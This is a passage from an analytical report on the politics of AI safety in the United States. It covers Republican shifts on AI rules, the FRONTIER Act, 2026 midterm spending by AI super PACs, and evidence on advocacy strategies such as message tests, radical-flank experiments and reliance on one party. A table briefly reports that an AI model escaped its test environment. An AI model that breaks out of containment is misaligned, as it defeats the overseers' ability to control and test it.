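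The campaign money had little visible effect. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, according to a tracker cited by Stan. Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans supported by either network lost, as did most Republicans in close races that night, though Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry.

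Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Democrats seemed to be heading for 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republican votes to end debate, and Trump would still have to sign the bill. Such a law would depend much more on one party's support than Obernolte and Trahan's bill did. By December, Trahan herself was making a party argument. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters supported safeguards in the midterms and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The same series included a Republican congressman's case for winning the AI race safely, so neither party had conceded the issue to the other.

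### Whether advocates turned Republicans against AI safety

Each time Republicans changed position, advocates had recently done something that might explain it, but so had other people.

| Republican response | What advocates had done | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to repeal Biden's order, 2023–24 | Helped to shape the order | Trump was running against Biden |
| Votes against the moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Campaigned against the moratorium | Governors and musicians defended laws they wanted |
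| White House restrictions on models, 2026 | Called for compulsory testing | A model found thousands of software flaws |
| Sponsorship of the FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Opposed the earlier draft | A model escaped its test environment, and companies wanted one national standard |

Some evidence supports the charge that advocates alienated Trump's supporters by siding with Democrats. The field's early election money went to a Democrat, and an organisation the field funded helped write Biden's rules. Anthropic later hired several of Biden's AI officials, which Sacks held against the company. The field's best-known candidates in 2026, Bores and Wiener, were also Democrats.

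But the strongest opposition came from technology investors and the officials close to them, who had financial or ideological reasons to want fast development. If ties to Democrats were the main problem, the populists around Trump should have been the most hostile, because they distrusted Biden's allies the most. Instead, people on *War Room* worked on the same side as safety groups in 2025, and Hawley had wanted to license AI models even before Biden's order. Companies and investors fought SB 1047 just as hard, though that dispute was largely among Democrats, so they would probably have lobbied Republicans against testing rules no matter who proposed them.

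The investors' influence can't explain how the opposition began, though, because Trump promised to cancel Biden's order in December 2023, about seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz announced that they supported him. They also had other reasons to back Trump, including cryptocurrency rules and taxes, so they might have done so even if the safety movement had been more careful. Their influence is easier to see in 2025, when Sacks, also an investor, was pressing for preemption from the White House.

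The timing of Trump's promise fits better with the view that Republicans turned away from the ideas because Biden had adopted them. The AI order was one of 78 actions that Trump cancelled on the same day, and in July 2024 Republican voters were far more likely than Democrats to favour repealing it when a pollster attached Biden's name to it. The damage did not last, although people who hold this view sometimes say it did, and Republicans rejected Biden's order more firmly than the idea of testing. Over the next two years, the testing institute survived under a new name, a Republican administration began restricting models, and three House Republicans sponsored a bill that would require audits.

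Even if Republicans objected to the order because it was Biden's, advocates could have refused in 2023 to support federal rules until Republicans publicly endorsed them. Some advocates argued for this, and criticised the order as a way around Congress that reduced risk only slightly. But Republicans controlled the House from January 2023, and a bill with sponsors from both parties couldn't get a vote even in 2026, when models were far more capable. Waiting for Republican support might have meant having no federal rules during the nearly 15 months that the order was in force. Whether the order was worth the hostility depends on how much its reporting rules achieved, which is hard to judge because most of the companies' reports were not public.

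Other people in the field say that advocates' choices made little difference to Republicans and that AI safety is in a fairly good position anyway. They cite the FRONTIER Act and the White House's alarm over Mythos. The order of events supports their view of the biggest changes. Advocates had called for tests for years, but the White House first considered them within weeks of learning that a model could break into widely used software. Safety groups didn't choose the dispute over data centres either, and by November 2026 it divided the parties in Congress most clearly.

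Advocates did have some influence on the FRONTIER Act. Scott Peters, one of its Democratic sponsors, credited researchers and civil society advocates with improving the bill, and some of the draft's problems disappeared after safety groups attacked it. Leicht suspects that their attacks also scared off sponsors. Several safety groups and unions, much of the industry and many House Democrats had opposed the draft, and the bill never got a floor vote, so the claim that almost every faction could agree on it was too optimistic. The advocates' position is also hard to call good, because it depends on a president who restricted two models in June and dismissed calls for a slowdown in September.

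The sequence of events can't show what Republicans would have done if Biden had never issued the order, or if advocates had worked mainly with Republicans in 2023. Too much changed at once in January 2025, when a new president, his AI adviser and the investors around them all gained influence. Trump's early promise to repeal the order is just as hard to interpret. His advisers may have objected to the reporting rules, to the sections on discrimination or simply to Biden, and his public remarks about censorship don't make clear which. Records of how his campaign chose the issue would help separate these explanations.

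## What advocates could do, and the evidence for each approach

Advocates have to choose what to do next without knowing how much their earlier work mattered. They disagree about whether to keep AI safety separate from other causes, join a broad popular coalition, rely on one party, or let individuals take sides while their organisations stay neutral.

Researchers have compared campaign messages about AI, but most experiments on endorsements, policy advocacy and radical protest were about other issues, such as Covid-19, climate change and animal rights. Those results apply to AI only if people judge AI researchers and protesters much as they judge other researchers and protesters.

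### Keeping AI safety apart from other causes

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* separates the politics that safety policy requires, such as arguing for licences and treaties, from "hobby politics", such as advocates' opinions on immigration or housing. It proposes three rules:

- Organisations should take no position on other subjects and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety.
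- The more publicly people speak for AI safety, the less they should say about their other causes.
- The field should deliberately recruit champions in both parties.

According to the essay, a universal message is unlikely to be enough, since climate campaigners had one and the parties still split. The essay attributes that split to industry lobbying, the kind of remedies proposed, and climate activists commenting on every other political cause. The explanation about activists has the weakest support of the three, because the main studies of the climate split didn't measure how often activists commented on other causes.

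Others who favour this approach suggest briefing journalists of different political leanings early and briefing both parties every year. They would keep a neutral relationship with AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased models. They also want AI companies to report incidents to a confidential database, as pilots do in aviation, so that politicians start from the same facts. That might help, but people can read the same facts and still become more divided, as they did in the nanotechnology experiment.

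In the comments on the essay, one critic offered the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman as a counterexample, since he posts about almost everything and readers can still tell that he takes climate change seriously. The essay's author replied that Stallman's manner had repeatedly damaged his own causes. Another critic thought that the real mistake had been keeping away from the left, and that safety researchers with a left-wing suspicion of profit would have campaigned against AI companies instead of joining them. The author answered that much of the left doubts AI will be transformative, and that Republicans such as Hawley and Blackburn are worth courting.

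### When advocacy costs trust

Scientists seem to lose little credibility when they campaign for a policy. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) cites a 2017 survey experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which advocating climate policy had limited or no effect on a scientist's credibility or on that of scientists in general. A researcher who calls for compulsory tests of AI models may lose just as little. But many AI researchers work for companies that the rules would affect, which gives listeners a reason to distrust them that doesn't apply to most climate scientists.

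Endorsing a candidate is much riskier. In the summer of 2021, Zhang surveyed 4,260 American adults. Half read that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020 and criticised Trump's handling of Covid-19, while the rest read about the journal's new visual design. The table shows the effect of reading about the endorsement, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

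| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| Trust that American scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| Trust that American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Belief that Biden would have handled Covid-19 better in 2020 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

Among Biden supporters, only the first effect was statistically significant. The endorsement reduced trust in *Nature* with almost no benefit, since it didn't detectably change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

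These figures allow a rough calculation of when an endorsement would pay. If a share *s* of an organisation's audience supports Trump and the rest support Biden, average trust in its knowledge rises only when:

0.11 × (1 − *s*) > 0.85 × *s*

That requires *s* to be below about 11%. An organisation that wants Congress to listen has a far more mixed audience.

The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement. But the endorsement had no detectable effect on whether people believed in human-caused climate change after reading a quotation attributed to the journal.

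Zhang measured these effects within a single survey, so the damage may fade. The message combined an endorsement with criticism of Trump, and criticism alone might have had a similar effect. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of the essay's exception for endorsements over AI safety. *Nature* endorsed Biden over science and the pandemic, which were its own subjects, and still lost trust. Supporting candidates from both parties, as Public First does, might avoid the problem, but Zhang didn't test that, or whether a safety researcher loses trust by posting about housing.

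### A coalition around jobs, children and corporate power

People who want a popular coalition think the AI safety movement is too small to win by itself. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued there that safety advocates would never match the industry's money and influence unless they allied with larger constituencies. In his view, voters' worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres all stem from unaccountable investors and executives controlling AI.

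Some experts within the field share this diagnosis. The 17 interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) often said the movement had made the mistake of relying too much on theoretical arguments, though they reached no consensus. Insularity was another common complaint, according to Transformer.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes building the coalition around opposition to concentrated power and sending people to town halls, unions and churches. It also suggests working with No Kings, a protest movement against Trump. Recruiting there would largely mean choosing a party. A reader commenting on Transformer objected that a purely left-wing movement wouldn't move a right-wing administration. The reader thought populist conservatives could be reached through their own concerns, including the fear of living permanently on government payments with no way to get ahead through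 work.

Leicht opposes building a popular movement, even one that can attract both sides. His first reason is that useful safety policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed to pause AI at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable demand, and its members might see any change to it as a betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count deaths. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no such public measure, so supporters can't easily tell whether a new demand serves the original purpose.

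He expects other causes to fill the gap. People who join because they dislike technology companies may prefer a popular measure against those companies to a dull one that makes AI safer. The dispute over data centres partly supports his view, since it brought many people into AI politics but also divided the parties in Congress.

Leicht also worries about authenticity. He thinks the Senate dropped the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 partly because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. If safety funders had visibly organised that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it. Opponents now accuse safety funders of organising such opposition. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a fake grassroots movement, even though one of its co-founders, Joe Allen, is a close associate of the *War Room* host Steve Bannon. Having a conservative co-founder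 therefore doesn't prevent the accusation, but the article is hostile to the group and doesn't establish whether the accusation is fair.

Leicht proposes several narrow groups instead of one movement, each representing a real constituency, such as artists or workers. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how little currently connects striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and researchers who worry about superintelligence. Narrow groups wouldn't need to agree on much to block a bill, but they may need to agree on more to write one.

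### What moves people to act

Tests of messages about AI support the coalition's choice of subjects. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each asking which of four randomly chosen messages would make people most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

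Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mainly on Trump voters and the oldest people. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, the group in which it did best, existential risk ranked only fourth of the six topics.

This method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks them but doesn't show whether any of them would make someone act. Even the lowest-ranked message might work better than saying nothing. Three messages are also a small sample of what advocates could say on a theme, and one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average.

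A British trial by Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes the March 2026 study, which randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then scored their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The group had said in an earlier funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance.

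Neither study measured whether a message makes the parties disagree more, but the partisan gaps in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey give a rough idea.

| Theme | American message test | British trial | Partisan gap in expecting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 | 21 points |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 | 16 points |
| Children | Second of six | Not tested separately | 9 points |
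| Human extinction | Last of six | 14 | No figure |

Messages about the environment did best in the British test, but the environment is also the AI issue that most divides Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Messages about children look safer for a campaign that wants supporters in both parties. The comparison is loose, because the British participants had no reason to react as Republicans or Democrats, and the American survey covered children's safety online while the message test covered children more generally.

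Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction do so badly because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth accelerates, and pay less attention to dangers that have no connection to their lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations on AI. They agree with Leicht that a movement focused narrowly on catastrophe is likely to fail, but conclude that advocates should start with everyday harms.

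A campaign about everyday harms might not produce rules against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots linked to suicides could lead to compulsory tests and independent audits, which would also apply to other dangers. They admit that legislators might stop at parental controls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed public anger over harm to children and grew into a broad system for regulating platforms. But an American president lacks the power that a British government with a parliamentary majority usually has to pass such a law without the opposition's support.

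Advocates needn't stop talking about extinction in the meantime. The same essay reports experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Coalition-builders need to know whether a message about jobs or children makes people more willing to support rules against catastrophe, but neither message test measured that.

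### Radical protesters and moderate groups

A larger movement would probably include people whose tactics others dislike. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Transformer reports that PauseAI condemned the attack.

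Radical tactics usually reduce support for the people who use them. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. Moderates in the same movement can still benefit from these tactics.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an invented animal rights group. Some learned that it held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked offices, poured animal blood on streets and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

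Support for the moderate group was about 0.14 standard deviations higher among people who had first read about radical tactics. The effect was the same size in the second experiment, which was on climate groups. The moderates seemed less extreme next to a violent group, and participants identified with them more. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost more than three times as much support as the moderates gained, and participants' party made no difference to the results.

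Radical tactics raised support for the moderates, but a radical demand, to end all human use of animals, had no significant effect. If that holds for AI, a group that peacefully demands a permanent ban on superintelligence would neither raise nor lower support for a group asking for audits.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favoured this result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them. Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports it. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil's protesters blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Greater awareness of the protesters was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, within two weeks. But *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two smaller experiments on environmental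 protests. In one, a radical group made the moderates more popular, while in the other it only became less popular itself.

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees them as separate. He doubts that it would in AI safety, where the same funders may support protesters and policy organisations. Participants in Simpson and colleagues' study read about two distinct groups, and no opponent told them that the groups were connected. AI companies' allies would have a strong incentive to tell the public that AI safety protesters and policy organisations are connected.

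### Relying on one party

Some advocates would accept a party split if one party took up the cause seriously, and were already arguing this when the entrepreneur Andrew Yang ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. They pointed out that plenty of major policy has come from partisan efforts, and that nobody would refuse to support Yang's plan to require a second person to authorise nuclear strikes for fear that it would become partisan. They also thought a party without a majority could still achieve something through agencies, and that private donors could carry on regardless of what the government did.

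How much one party can do depends mostly on which offices it holds. Suppose every Democrat in Congress supports mandatory tests for the most powerful AI models and every Republican opposes them.

| What Democrats hold | A law requiring tests | Money for testing, or a tax on AI | Executive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, House and 60 senators | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Presidency, House and 50 to 59 senators | Blocked in the Senate | Can pass | Yes |
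| House and Senate, but not the presidency | Blocked | President can veto it | No |
| Presidency only | Blocked | Blocked | Yes, until the next president |
| 41 senators and nothing else | Blocked | Blocked | No |

The difference in the second row comes from budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental, which would almost certainly rule out a testing requirement. Parties look for ways around these rules, as in 2025, when Senate Republicans tried to fit the moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill by tying it to federal money for broadband.

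One party held the presidency and both chambers for about 14 of the 46 years from the start of 1981 to the end of 2026, or 31% of the time. Democrats had about six of those years and Republicans about eight. Such control has become more common, with about 12 of those 14 years falling in the 26 years since the start of 2001. The governing party also had 60 Senate votes only once, when Democrats held them for about six months in total between July 2009 and February 2010, or roughly 1% of the whole period. They used that majority to pass the Affordable Care Act through the Senate with exactly 60 votes.

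Democrats seem likely to have 56 senators in January 2027, 11 short of the two-thirds needed in the Senate to override a veto by Trump. They could not hold both the presidency and Congress before January 2029. Even then, they would need Republican votes for a testing law unless they had 60 senators or abolished the 60-vote rule. A simple majority can abolish it, but in 2022 two Democratic senators refused to make even a limited exception for voting rights.

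The filibuster would also protect a law once it had passed, because opponents would need 60 Senate votes to repeal it by ordinary legislation. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, whereas the Affordable Care Act survived a determined Republican attempt to repeal it. Forty-one united senators can also block a bill to preempt state laws, unless the majority can pass it through budget reconciliation. Support from one party is therefore quite useful for defending existing rules and for passing new ones in the many states that a single party controls, but it is unlikely to produce a sweeping federal law soon.

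Relying on Democrats would also mean relying less on the people who currently run federal agencies. A Republican administration restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Advocates who expect dangerous AI before 2029 have a particularly strong reason to keep talking with that administration.

### Open partisanship by individuals

Individuals could take sides while their organisations stay neutral. *Politics is an EA blindspot* cautiously argues for more political openness in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplied much of AI safety's early talent and money. It argues that people who avoid partisan subjects in public take them less seriously and don't do the research that depends on them. As a result, they poorly understand the US government, which may affect their causes more than anyone else does. The essay still favours keeping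 most of the community nonpartisan. As a safeguard, the discussion below it suggests that people with partisan views avoid seeming to speak for EA or AI safety.

Participants in that discussion cited the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid, which surprised many people in the movement. Before the 2024 election, one participant had predicted that aid would be about $16 billion higher over four years if Harris won. Better forecasts might have helped charities prepare. Another participant doubted that the movement could have changed the election even with all its resources, and thought that trying would have antagonised Trump.

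The discussion also showed how hard it is to keep personal views separate from the movement's. One participant wrote that nobody could coherently support both effective altruism and Trump. A Republican congressional aide who read that might not realize it was only one member's opinion. *The current AI strategic landscape* is more careful. Its author is openly left-wing and wants a movement that includes everyone, but does not want to pretend to be conservative.

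American tax law separates charities, which can't endorse candidates, from sister organisations that can, but people outside AI safety may ignore the distinction. Leicht writes that in 2025 senior officials were already watching where AI safety money went, and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the field's major funders.

No experiment seems to have tested whether an employee's politics damage trust in an AI safety organisation. In the closest one, Zhang's, *Nature*'s endorsement of a candidate also reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 15% to 25% as much as it reduced their trust in *Nature*. A prominent safety researcher who campaigned for a Democrat could plausibly reduce trust in colleagues in a similar way, while a little-known junior employee would probably do less harm. That fits the advice in *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* that the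 most public figures should be the most restrained.

Zhang also found that the endorsement damaged trust two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. People who are open about their party from the start may therefore lose less trust than those whose views become known later, though Republicans may also trust them less to begin with.
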